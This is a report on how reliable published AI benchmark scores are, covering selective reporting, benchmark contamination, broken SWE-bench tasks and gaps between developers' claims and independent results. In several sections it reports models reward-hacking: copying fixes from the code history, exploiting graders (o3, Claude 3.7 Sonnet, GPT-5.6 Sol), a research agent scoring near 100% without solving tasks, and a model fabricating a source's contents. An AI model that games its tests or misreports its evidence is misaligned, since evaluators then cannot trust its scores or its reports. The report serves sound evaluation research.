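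In an unverified post, someone who claimed to work in Meta's generative AI group separately accused Meta of training Llama 4 on benchmark questions. The person alleged that managers had suggested mixing test sets into the later stages of training. Ahmad Al-Dahle, the group's head, replied that this was "simply not true" and that "we would never do that", and attributed uneven quality to software that still needed adjusting. Forlini later wrote that Meta had denied boosting its scores with an internal version. But in the statement that VentureBeat printed, Meta denied only training on test sets, and its announcement had mentioned the experimental version.

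In January 2026 Yann LeCun, who was leaving Meta, told the Financial Times that the "results were fudged a little bit". Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* quotes him as saying that the team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results". His account supports the complaint about switching models and suggests that the practice went beyond Arena, but it does not support the allegation about training on test questions. He was not a neutral witness, because he was leaving to found his own company and, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, gave a grim account of Meta's AI work in general.

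Reporting the best variant for each benchmark distorts a table more than reporting one variant for all of them, because every row gets the full boost from picking the highest score. The table then describes a combination of strengths that no single model has.

### How many hidden variants can a lead survive?

An outsider who knew how many variants a company had tested and how strongly their scores were correlated could easily correct for the selection. Normally, however, the public sees only the submitted model's score and cannot tell whether it was the only one or the best of fifty.

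Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, therefore ask how many hidden variants there could have been before a published lead stopped being statistical evidence that the company has a better model than a particular rival. For each assumed minimum correlation between variants, they calculate the largest number at which the lead would still be significant at the 5% level, and they plot the results as a sensitivity curve. A value of 17 at a correlation of 0.56, for example, means that the lead would still be significant if the company had tried up to 17 variants and every pair had a correlation of at least 0.56. It is not an estimate of how many the company tried.

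The curve replaces one unknown number with an assumption about another, the correlation between variants, and that assumption is hard to check. In one family of models that Yang and Chen trained, the typical correlation was 0.90 when they pooled all the questions but 0.46 for the score that determined the ranking. That score gave equal weight to a mathematics test with 1,319 questions and a knowledge test with 14,042. The smaller test was much noisier, so it contributed 91% of the score's variance. When Yang and Chen treated the knowledge test's subjects, rather than its questions, as the sample, the correlation for the ranking score rose from 0.46 to 0.92.

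They applied the method to the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, and examined 394 claims that a model was better than a neighbour from another provider. Of these, 391 lacked statistical support even before any correction for hidden variants. The median lead was 0.17 standard errors, when about 1.64 was needed. Ordinary noise was enough to explain the order of almost all these pairs, though models far apart in the ranking may still differ clearly.

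Hidden selection did matter for the model in first place, which led by 2.6 standard errors. With assumed correlations between variants of 0.42 to 0.56, its lead would pass the test with about 13 to 17 hidden variants but not with 27. It would pass with 27 only if every pair of variants had a correlation of at least 0.69, or 0.85 once Yang and Chen allow for errors in their estimates. On a later edition of the leaderboard, by contrast, the fourth-placed model's lead passed every version of the test with 27 variants.

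The number 27 comes from Meta's testing on Arena, and nobody has shown that any company tried that many variants for the Open LLM Leaderboard. Yang and Chen also write that Meta released the best of its 27 variants, but Singh and colleagues could not establish this without the private scores. The method also assumes that the company settled on its candidates in advance, so it doesn't cover a company that keeps training new variants in response to benchmark results. Yang and Chen suggest that leaderboards ask for the number of candidates and a record of when the company fixed the list. Retesting the chosen model on new data would also give a score that played no part in choosing it.

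### Benchmarks, rivals and charts

Choosing among benchmarks can produce a lead in much the same way. Suppose two models are equally good and each has an even chance of leading on any benchmark. If the results are independent, a developer that runs ten benchmarks has about a 95% chance of leading on at least three, and it can publish a table of only three that it leads on. Developers can also have good reasons to leave a benchmark out, such as faulty questions or saturation. Readers can look for signs of selection by checking which benchmarks the developer used for its previous model and has since dropped.

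Meta's announcement of Llama 4 shows how the choice of benchmarks and the choice of rivals can together make a model look stronger. Meta compares Behemoth, a larger model still in training, with one model each from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI (Gemini 2.0 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4.5), and claims that Behemoth did better on "several" science and mathematics benchmarks. The claim doesn't include how many others Meta tried. *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Behemoth beat those three models but fell behind OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Meta's choice of rivals was reasonable, since it described Behemoth elsewhere in the announcement as state of the art among "non-reasoning models", and the three stronger rivals were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. However, the summary at the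 top of the page omits that qualification, and a customer choosing a model for mathematics would want to know about all six rivals.

A chart can exaggerate a difference even if the developer has left nothing out. If one model scores 84% and another 86%, bars drawn from zero look almost equal. On an axis that starts at 80%, the second bar is one and a half times as tall as the first. The developer can also choose which quantity to plot. An improvement from 96% to 98% correct looks slight, but a chart of the same results as error rates shows the errors falling by half. A careful reader can correct for most of these effects if the chart has labelled axes and error bars. Those would not have revealed that Meta's chart of Arena scores against cost used the score of the unreleased version of Maverick, as Lambert noticed.

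### The revised Astra table

OpenAI published its GPT-6 Astra launch post shortly after 2 p.m. Eastern time on September 3, 2026, then withdrew it and put it back later that afternoon. It told Forlini that it could not disclose the reason but that the benchmark figures had nothing to do with it. Forlini compared archived copies and found changes to five benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Model | First version | Later versions |
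|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination (lower is better) | Astra | 4.2% | 2%, then 4.2% |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.2% | 9.4%, then 12.2% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 78%, then 83% |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 80.5%, then 83% |
| Browser exploits | GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.5% | 11.5% |
| Coding | Astra | 57.7% | 57.9% |
| HealthBench Professional | Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.6% | 58.1% |
| | Claude Opus 5 | 54.5% | 56.4% |

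The first set of changes raised Astra's lead over Fable 5.1 in mathematics from about 10 points to 20, and a later correction reduced it to about 15. The percentages are consistent with a test of 41 problems, on which Fable 5.1 would have gone from 36 correct answers to 32 and then to 34. On a test that small, a few problems can change a score by much more than the "few percentage points" of noise that OpenAI described.

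Forlini reports that separate research teams at OpenAI calculate the figures and send them to a central team for publication. OpenAI said that adjustments between the draft and final version are normal, and that its fixes were meant to show the performance of models customers can use. That explanation fits the browser-exploit row, where OpenAI was considering returning to 5.5% because the 11.5% came from a setting it doesn't sell. Outsiders have little information about the hallucination row. Reuel and Hardy told Forlini that the system card doesn't even give the number of test items.

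If OpenAI had rerun tests and kept whichever result favoured Astra, the calculation for multiple variants would apply, and choosing the better of two equally valid runs would raise the score by about half a standard error. The archived copies don't show that OpenAI did this, and some of the changes favoured Anthropic. OpenAI does openly report the highest score from any effort setting. Where settings perform about equally well, choosing the best of six would raise the score by about 1.3 standard errors if the scores were independent.

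Chen, of Snorkel AI, would like companies that revise a benchmark figure to report what changed in the assessment. For the Astra table, that would mean a dated note beside each of the five rows, with the old figure, the new figure and the reason for the change.

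## When does a high score fail to show the ability it is named for?

Even a fully disclosed score can be poor evidence of the ability the benchmark is named for. The model may have seen the answers in training. The tests may fail correct work or pass incomplete work, or the model may find a way to score without doing the task. Researchers have found all of these problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair problems that was the usual measure of a model's coding ability for about eighteen months.

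### How SWE-bench Verified became a launch figure

Each problem starts from an issue (a bug report or request) that someone filed on the code-sharing site GitHub for one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the text of the issue and the code from before the project's developers resolved it, and has to write its own fix. The benchmark's software then runs two groups of tests that the model has not seen. One group fails on the old code and should pass after a correct fix. The other already passes on the old code and should still pass, to confirm that the fix has not broken anything else. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

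The original SWE-bench appeared in 2023. OpenAI found that some of its tests rejected correct fixes and some problem descriptions were too vague, so in 2024 it had software engineers review 1,699 problems, three engineers to a problem, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI contrasted this version with benchmarks made of isolated programming puzzles, because its problems require work inside a large body of existing code. The score became standard in launch announcements and, according to Ganhotra's *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (2026), in sales decks, executive briefings and companies' plans for adopting AI tools.

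### What OpenAI's audit found

Progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed by early 2026, with the top score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined whether the remaining failures were due to the models or to the benchmark. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and they found serious faults in 82 (59.4%).

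In 49 of the 82 problems, the tests required an implementation detail that the description did not mention. For example, one task is to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints, but the tests import a function named `get_annotation`, so a correct solution that gives the function another name fails. In another 26, the tests checked for behaviour that the description left out. In one case, a project had fixed three issues in a single change, and the benchmark tested all three but described only one. The other seven had miscellaneous faults.

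The 59.4% figure covers only the 138 problems that OpenAI audited. OpenAI chose them because o3 kept failing them, which can happen when a test rejects correct answers, so faulty problems were bound to be more common in this sample than in the rest. The 82 faulty problems make up 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. The true rate could be higher, because OpenAI did not audit the other 362. Few of those are likely to have tests that are too strict, since o3 passed them reliably, but some may have tests that are too lenient.

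Overly strict tests lower a model's score. If all 82 problems were impossible to solve from their descriptions, a model with nothing else to go on could score at most 83.6%. But a model that remembered the project's real fix would know what to call the function. Contamination is therefore especially helpful on faulty problems, and OpenAI first noticed it there.

### Models that remembered the fix

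GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. If it relied on memory for all of them, memory added 6.2 points to its score. In one problem, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django, the web framework in question, had added such a parameter around version 4.1. A programmer who follows Django might know that too, so this example doesn't prove that the model was trained on the benchmark itself.

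OpenAI then ran a more direct experiment. It gave GPT-5 the description, tests and original fix for each problem, and 15 turns to draw details out of GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. For the strongest cases, another model checked that GPT-5's questions had not given too much away. All three tested models could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem statement for at least some problems. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a code comment word for word. Gemini 3 Flash produced a problem's description and fix when given only the problem's identifier.

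The experiment shows that the models had been trained on some of the material, but OpenAI did not publish how many problems each model had memorized or how many points this added to its score. OpenAI also had a competitive interest in giving up the benchmark, since Anthropic's models had held the top scores for most of its history, according to METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). But the evidence counts against OpenAI's own model as much as the others, and OpenAI published several of the exchanges. It did not release its verdicts on individual problems, as Ganhotra complains, so outsiders cannot recalculate any model's score on only the sound ones.

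### Ways to detect contamination

Questioning a model until it recites an answer works only if the model has memorised the text nearly word for word. Researchers have several other checks.

Anyone with the training data can search it for long runs of words that also occur in the test. A match proves that the text was in the data, but not that the model learned the answer from it. Searching for exact wording also misses paraphrases and translations. Outsiders can search only the few training sets that are public. Ganhotra cites a 2024 result by Riddell, Ni and Cohan on HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short programming exercises. Models' performance differed by 32% to 62.5% between the exercises most and least similar to their training data. Memorisation may not explain the whole gap, because common types of exercise are likely both to be easier and to have more similar examples in the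 data.

A canary string is a long random code that a benchmark's makers put into its files. Before training a model, developers can discard any document that contains the code, and OpenAI urges them to do so strictly. Outsiders can ask a finished model to complete the code from its first few characters. Nobody can guess a long random code, so a model that completes it must have trained on a document that contained it, though that document may have been a web page that quoted the code without any of the questions. A model's failure to complete the code is little evidence that it didn't train on the questions, because people often copy questions without the code, and models retain only a small part of their training text word for word.

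Researchers can also write a new test using the same method as the old one and compare a model's scores on the two. Suppose a model gets 90% on 1,000 public questions and 84% on 1,000 new ones. The standard error of the difference is about 1.5 points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but the new questions may be harder. To rule this out, the researchers need to give both tests to people or to models trained before the public test existed. If the two tests are equally hard and a model does equally well on both, memorising the public questions probably didn't raise its score.

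Comparing a benchmark with similar existing tasks takes less work but is less conclusive. Given only the text of an issue and none of the code, o3-mini could name the file that needed fixing for up to 76% of SWE-bench Verified problems. Models did substantially worse on tasks from outside the benchmark. Some of that difference may be due to general familiarity with famous projects rather than exposure to the benchmark.

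Questions that appeared after a model's training data ends are safer still. LiveCodeBench collects programming problems with their dates, so an evaluator can score a model separately on problems from before and after the training cut-off. A sharp drop in score after the cut-off suggests contamination, unless the later problems are harder. The method depends on the developer giving the right cut-off date, including for data added late in training. A supposedly new problem may also be an old one under another name, and later models may have trained on problems that were new when they were collected.

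Evaluators can test whether a model depends on the published form of a question by rewording it, for example by changing the names and numbers in a mathematics problem or shuffling the options in a multiple-choice one. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark in which models build on their own earlier code, has some tasks whose official test suites are public. It therefore also uses altered tests, such as tests for the Ethereum blockchain with different account balances, which a program that only stored the published answers would fail. A lower score after rewording shows that the model relied on the original form, provided the change hasn't made the question harder. An unchanged score doesn't rule out contamination, since a model can learn a solution well enough to recognise it in other words.

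The last check is a statistical test that Oren, Meister and colleagues described in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (2023). Most benchmarks list their questions in an arbitrary order. A model that has never seen the file has no reason to find that order more probable than any other. The evaluator has the model calculate the probability of the whole file in its published order and in m random orders. If r of the random orders are at least as probable as the published one, the p-value is

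p = (r + 1)/(m + 1).

If none of 99 random orders is as probable as the published one, p is 1/100, meaning that an uncontaminated model would produce such a result only 1% of the time. The test is especially useful because its rate of false alarms is known. However, it can only detect training on questions in their published order, so it misses cases where the developer shuffled them or the training data contained them one at a time on scattered web pages. It also requires the probabilities that the model assigns to a given text, which many commercial services do not provide, and it cannot measure how much the exposure raised the score.

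### SWE-bench Pro had the same trouble

In February 2026 OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark from the company Scale AI with 731 public tasks in four programming languages. OpenAI had checked it for contamination and found fewer and milder cases, and no model could recite a complete fix. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, had already announced in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* that it would track models' scores on the benchmark. But when OpenAI audited the tasks in July, it estimated that about 30% were broken and withdrew the recommendation.

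In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter first flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. After AI agents examined these more closely, a researcher made the final decision that 200 were broken, or 27.4% of the public set. In a separate review, five engineers examined each flagged task and judged 249 to be broken, or 34.1%. Unlike the 59.4%, these percentages are shares of the whole public set, but nobody closely reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter passed.

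The best models had reached 80.3% on this set, or about 587 tasks. If 200 tasks were broken, only 531 were sound, so a model with that score must have passed at least 56 broken ones, or at least 105 by the engineers' count. Some of these tasks had lenient tests that let incomplete fixes through, but OpenAI's agents found that fault in only about 30 tasks and the engineers in about 69. The remaining passes must have come from tasks with other faults, such as overly strict tests. A model can pass those by happening to choose the expected implementation, remembering it, or looking it up. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' code histories.

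OpenAI was again judging a test of its own products, but this time it had to retract its own advice. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, includes a separate claim that a full audit found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. That range is lower than OpenAI's estimate of broken tasks, but a broken task can still be solvable. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) notes that 28 of the 89 command-line tasks in another benchmark, Terminal-Bench, were revised for its improved release after a community review.

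### IQuest-Coder and the answers in the code history

Early in 2026, IQuest-Coder, an open model with 40 billion parameters, beat much larger competitors with a claimed 81.4% on SWE-bench Verified. Projects on GitHub keep a history of every change to their code. According to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*, a developer known as Xeophon discovered that the test environment contained the complete history, including changes made after the issue was reported. The model could look up how the project had fixed the bug. It did so for about a quarter of its correct answers, according to a later paper from the University of California, Berkeley.

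Cleaning the training data could not have prevented this, because the model found the answers during the test. The *IQuest-Coder-V1 Technical Report* (2026) describes efforts to remove training text that overlapped with common benchmarks. The review site aicybr reports in *IQuest-Coder-V1* that the developer blamed the outdated software images used for the test environment, reran the test in the official environment and published a corrected score of 76.2%.

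The model could apparently solve most of the problems for which it had copied solutions. Its score of 81.4% means it solved 407 problems, and it copied about a quarter of those solutions, or roughly 102. If it could not have solved any of those 102 problems without copying, its corrected score would have been about 61%, but it lost only 26 problems. This inference assumes that its other results changed little between the two runs, and both scores come from the developer. Epoch AI avoids such copying in its own runs of SWE-bench Verified by deleting all history after the original issue and cutting off network access.

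### Top scores without any solutions

In April 2026 a Berkeley team used an AI agent to look for ways to score points on eight well-known benchmarks without doing the tasks. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the agent scored 100% or very nearly that on six of them, about 98% on a seventh and 73% on the last. The team's full paper, *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), followed in May and covered ten benchmarks. It reports near-perfect scores on nine of them, including SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench, with no tasks solved. The team counted 219 separate flaws.

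The main weakness was poor separation between the system taking the test and the software grading it. In several benchmarks, both ran in the same environment, or the grader relied on a report that the system could alter. Other benchmarks left reference answers where the system could access them, or gave credit for answers that only resembled the right one.

Wang and colleagues then had a second AI agent repair the benchmarks. The repairs stopped nearly all the original exploits, but when the team attacked again, the share of exploitable tasks had fallen by more than half on only four benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained highly exploitable because of flaws in their basic design. On the four better-designed benchmarks, repeated rounds of attack and repair reduced the share of exploitable tasks to under 10%, and to zero on two of them.

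The agent was designed to exploit the grader, so these results do not show that any published score came from cheating. But ordinary models sometimes exploit graders without being told to, as METR found with GPT-5.6 Sol. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier METR finding that o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet exploited the scoring in more than 30% of evaluation runs.

A model can also get undeserved credit without attacking the grader. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) calls these cases "unearned" passes. In one, a model retrieved only the opening lines of an article about famous artworks, which included none of the list it needed. It still said the article confirmed that a work was number 17 on the list. This looks like fabrication rather than an exploit, and better security would not prevent it.

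Newer benchmarks have begun to guard against exploits. *Multi-step SWE* rebuilds each program from the model's source code and runs it under an account that cannot read the expected answers or change the score. *OWE-Bench* (2026), an engineering benchmark, had language models read every run on its leaderboard and had people check each exploit it counted. It publishes the exploit attempts and the scores they earned, along with 11 borderline cases it did not count.

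### Do the tasks represent the ability?

A benchmark with sound tests, no contamination and no exploits can still fail to measure the ability it is named for, a problem known as poor construct validity. Software engineering includes designing systems, agreeing on requirements and maintaining code for years, but SWE-bench Verified only tests fixing issues in 12 Python projects. In a sample of its problems that METR studied, the human fix changed about 17 lines on average.

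METR tested one part of the gap, the difference between code that passes the tests and code that a project would accept. It recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a project, from three of the 12 projects. They reviewed 296 AI-written fixes and 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already accepted, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. Maintainers can be inconsistent, and these four accepted only 68% of the human fixes, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. A model with a 34% acceptance rate would get an adjusted score of 50%.

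After this adjustment, the models' acceptance rates were on average 24 points below their benchmark scores. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the fixes that passed the tests, some for style and others because they broke other code or did not resolve the issue. METR's margins of error understate the uncertainty in the gap because they leave out the uncertainty in the baseline. The 68% baseline comes from only 47 human fixes and has a standard error of nearly 7 points. The newest model METR tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code, because they had one attempt each and no feedback, whereas a human contributor can usually revise a rejected change.

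One of METR's results seems to conflict with OpenAI's audit. METR also gave the maintainers 31 fixes that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and they judged that the tests had rejected a valid fix on only one issue. With so few issues, the 95% confidence interval for that rate runs up to about 19%. The reviewers also used different criteria. OpenAI's engineers checked whether the tests required something that the description did not, while METR's maintainers decided whether they would accept the code. They might well reject a fix that did what the description asked but did not suit the project.

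The Decoder mentions a study of 445 papers on benchmarks that found flaws in definitions, choice of tasks or statistical analysis in nearly all of them. METR still regards benchmark scores as useful for comparing models. They are less useful for predicting what happens when people use a model in their work. In early 2025 the best models could complete 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified on their own, yet METR found that open-source developers worked more slowly when they used AI.

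## How far do developers' scores differ from independent measurements?

The gap depends on the benchmark. On one multiple-choice exam, developers' scores average less than a point above independent ones. In a larger collection covering 15 benchmarks, the average gap is five points. On coding tasks, some independent scores have been far below the developer's because the independent testers' software did not suit the model.

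### Eight models on GPQA Diamond

Epoch AI compared developers' scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 science questions, with its own results. For each of eight developers, it used the model that had performed best among those it had tested.

| Model | Developer's score | Epoch AI's score | Difference | Epoch AI's standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 | 3.2 |
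| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 | 2.7 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | −2.7 | 2.7 |

None of the eight differences is statistically significant. On average, the developers' scores are 0.7 points higher than Epoch AI's. Six of the eight are higher, but if each score were equally likely to be higher or lower, six or more would be higher about 14% of the time. Mistral had not published a score for its model, so Epoch AI used one from a third party that Mistral had endorsed. Without Mistral, the average difference is 1.1 points.

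The comparison could easily have missed a small bias. For a single model, a difference had to be at least about twice the standard error to be statistically significant. That threshold was 4 points for Grok 4 and more than 6 for Claude Opus 4.1. The average difference over eight models is more precise, with a standard error of about 1 point if the errors are independent. It is compatible with anything from developers understating their scores by about 1 point to overstating them by 2.5.

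Since the developers used the same 198 questions, a question-by-question comparison would be more precise, but it would require them to publish their models' answers.

Epoch AI concludes that systematic overestimation is rare, and it found no sign that developers had raised their scores by majority voting. It cautions that the result may not apply to other benchmarks or to the developers' other models.

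### A five-point gap across 15 benchmarks

*Close, But How Close?* (2026), from the Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR), covers more benchmarks and reports a larger gap between developers' scores and independent ones. Sam Donahue, who did the work as a SPAR fellow, focused on how far Chinese models trail American ones (Donahue, *About This Project*, 2026). He found both a developer's score and an independent one for 194 combinations of a model and a benchmark. The developers' scores were 5.0 points higher on average (95% confidence interval: 3.5 to 6.6 points). This gap did not differ significantly between American and Chinese developers.

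The scores came from three databases. The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs its own tests, LLM Stats collects developers' claims, and Epoch AI's database contains both. Because the three use different names for the same models and benchmarks, Donahue had a language model match them, with three further passes for uncertain matches. He then checked whether the two scores in each pair came from the same model version, the same edition of the benchmark and the same test method. When the sources did not describe the method, the language model judged whether it was the same.

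The project's website is inconsistent about the mean gap. SPAR's *How We Built This* reports that MiMo-V2-Flash scored 83.7% on GPQA Diamond according to its developer and 83.5% according to Artificial Analysis, and calls this 0.2-point gap "typical of the overall mean". That cannot be right if the mean is 5.0 points. The 5.0 figure appears on two other pages of the site, once with a confidence interval, so the remark about 0.2 is probably the mistake.

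The gaps also varied widely around the average. If the 194 pairs were independent, the confidence interval implies a standard deviation of about 11 points. SPAR describes the distribution of gaps as skewed to the right, so some very large gaps pull the average up, and many pairs may have nearly agreed.

The project's own audit lists 27 methodological problems, including that it favours reasoning models when choosing variants, converts scores to a common scale only roughly and sets arbitrary cut-offs for outliers. The project shows no sign of peer review, and its suggested citation names no journal.

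Even if the five-point average is right, developers may not have exaggerated. They often report results from their best settings, whereas an independent tester may use the same settings for every model. For example, OpenAI said in December 2024 that its o3 model could solve over 25% of FrontierMath problems "in aggressive test-time compute settings". BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* calls that figure "likely an upper bound". If the language model did not detect such a difference in settings, the pair would count as over-reporting.

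LLM Stats' *Benchmaxxed AI Models* also compares developers' claims with outside evidence, for 49 coding models. It reports a correlation of 0.79, so models with high claimed scores tend to do well in outside tests too. But the correlation would be the same if every developer added five points to its score, so it doesn't measure average inflation. The site also shows the average gap between each developer's claims and the outside evidence, but describes such figures as "risk signals, not accusations".

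### Most scores have only one source

Both comparisons need two scores for the same model on the same benchmark, and these are rarely available. By June 2026, Reuel and colleagues had gathered 101,955 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks, but 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party.

Most of the 98.2% of results that have a single source come from third parties, so the figure does not mean that 98.2% of developers' claims go unchecked. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test, 383 of 401 models had only third-party scores. Developers had published scores for the other 18, and 12 of those also had independent scores. Results from the developer alone were most common on agent benchmarks, at 15.1%, and rare on safety benchmarks, at 0.8%.

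A claim is also hard to check without the test's settings. In 96.5% of cases, the record lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test. For ordinary benchmarks, Reuel and colleagues required only the temperature and maximum output length. In the 180 model-benchmark pairs with results from both a developer and an outsider, the developers' entries contained none of the basic settings, and the outsiders' contained 16.6% of them on average. The database relies partly on automatic collection from leaderboards, so it may lack settings that a developer disclosed elsewhere.

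In 181 cases, several organisations had reported comparable scores for the same model, benchmark and measure, and the scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of them (51.9%). These cases are a tiny part of the record. Among all model-benchmark pairs with more than one source, only 7.2% had a difference above 5%, presumably because this count includes pairs with no directly comparable scores.

A difference between two scores does not prove that the developer inflated one of them. GPT-5's scores on the mathematics test MATH-500 range from 84.7% on LLM Stats to 98.9% from Artificial Analysis. If the developer had inflated a score, one would expect the independent firm's figure to be the lower one, but it is the higher. Llama 3.2 scored 20.9% on MMLU-Pro according to Hugging Face and 61.8% according to Arcadia Impact, neither of which developed the model. Meta released Llama 3.2 in several sizes,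 so the two organisations may have tested different models under the same name.

The 5% threshold also doesn't account for chance. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition with 30 questions, two extra correct answers raise a score by 6.7 points.

These findings are compatible with Epoch AI's. GPQA Diamond has a fixed set of questions with definite answers, and anyone with access to a model can run it cheaply. Agreement between developers' and independent scores on it is good evidence about scores on similar exams, but weaker evidence about scores on long tasks, where the scaffold matters more and the developer is more often the only source.

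Comparisons with rival models often go unchecked too. *The Novelty Exposed* (2026) examined 40 technical reports on open models and found that only eight included any third-party evaluation. In a separate count, eight reports had rerun the rival models under one setup, while 22 had copied some or all of the rivals' scores from elsewhere. Copying can spread an error or an unusual setting from one report to others.

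### Reproducing scores on coding tasks

The broadest recent check of scores on agent benchmarks is more favourable to developers. In *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) ran 38 models in a scaffold they built at Amazon's AWS AI Labs. They ran each model five times on each benchmark they tested it on and compared the average with the published score, where one existed.

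| Benchmark | Published score within their 95% interval | Published score below it | Published score above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 14 | 2 | 1 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Deep-SWE | 12 | 5 | 0 |
| Models added later | 6 | 0 | 0 |

They matched or beat 61 of the 66 published scores. Some of the Deep-SWE scores came from the benchmark's own leaderboard, so not all 66 are developers' claims.

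Four of the five scores that Gupta and colleagues could not reach were on SWE-bench Pro, where only two of 11 published scores fell within their interval. As in the IQuest-Coder case, models could find fixes in the code history left in the public test environments. Gupta and colleagues estimate that this raised the affected models' scores by up to 6.9%. It may explain why they could not reach some of the four scores, but they did not establish that the developers' own runs had benefited from it.

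The results show that most of the published scores can be reached, but customers may not reach them with ordinary tools, because Gupta and colleagues adapted their scaffold to each family of models. For example, they gave Claude models a target number of tool calls, and they removed line numbers from Grok's input files because the model had trouble with them.

*In harmony with gpt-oss* (Mavrin, 2026) investigated a much larger gap. OpenAI had published a score of 62.4% on SWE-bench Verified for its open model gpt-oss-120b, but the benchmark's public leaderboard listed 26%. In the leaderboard's logs, the model tried 860 times to use `apply_patch`, an editing tool that the scaffold did not provide. OpenAI had not disclosed which tools it used in its own tests.

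Mavrin identified the missing tools by giving the smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, tasks with no tools defined and recording which ones it tried to call. He then supplied those tools and wrote software that used the message format from the model's training. At high reasoning effort, the model scored 60.4%, against OpenAI's published 60.7%. He repeated runs in which it ran out of space for its conversation, which may have raised the score. At medium effort, without those repeats, it scored 53.3%, against OpenAI's 53.2%. He did not retest the larger model, but the same faults probably account for much of its 36-point gap.

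Another attempt to reproduce a developer's score failed. The developers of OpenSWE, an open coding model, reported 62.4% on all 500 SWE-bench Verified problems. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) reports that the released model scored 44.0% on 100 of those problems, with a scaffold configuration from OpenSWE's developers. The standard error of that result is about 5 points, so the 18-point gap is unlikely to be chance if the 100 problems were a random sample. But they may have been harder than the rest, and the researchers caution that the two scores are not directly comparable. They left OpenSWE out of their main table.

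Readers cannot always establish why two scores differ. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) begins with two SWE-bench Verified scores for nominally the same model, about ten points apart. One test used the official scaffold and the other a custom one. The official scaffold had since changed, and an afternoon of reading did not reveal which version the first test used.

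Independent scores can also change. In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, test environments and token limits for SWE-bench Verified. When it retested important models, their scores rose significantly. Comparing developers' claims with Epoch AI's earlier results would have shown larger gaps, partly because the earlier setup was weaker.

### Academic tests of outdated models

Independent studies can also make AI look weaker than it is, because many of them test outdated models. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined 18,574 academic papers that tested language models in fields such as medicine, law and education. It measured how far each paper's models were behind the best public model at the time of the test, using the Epoch Capabilities Index. This index combines results from many benchmarks and gives GPT-5 a score of 150.

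Among the 12,668 papers in this analysis, the median gap was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap was growing by about 4 points a year. But only 18.4% of the papers available in full gave the date of the test, so the researchers estimated most of the dates. If an estimate is too late, models released after the test count as available and the gap looks too large. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and whose models had a score on the index, the median gap was 3.5 points.

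A test of an older model can be accurate for that model but mislead when researchers generalise from it. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" as a whole. They give the invented example of a clinical study that tests GPT-4o mini without reasoning, tools or web search and leads to the headline "AI fails at clinical diagnosis". Their paper is a preprint, and they did not repeat any of the studies with newer models, some of which might fail the same tests.

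## What do developers' reports on safety tests include, and what do they leave out?

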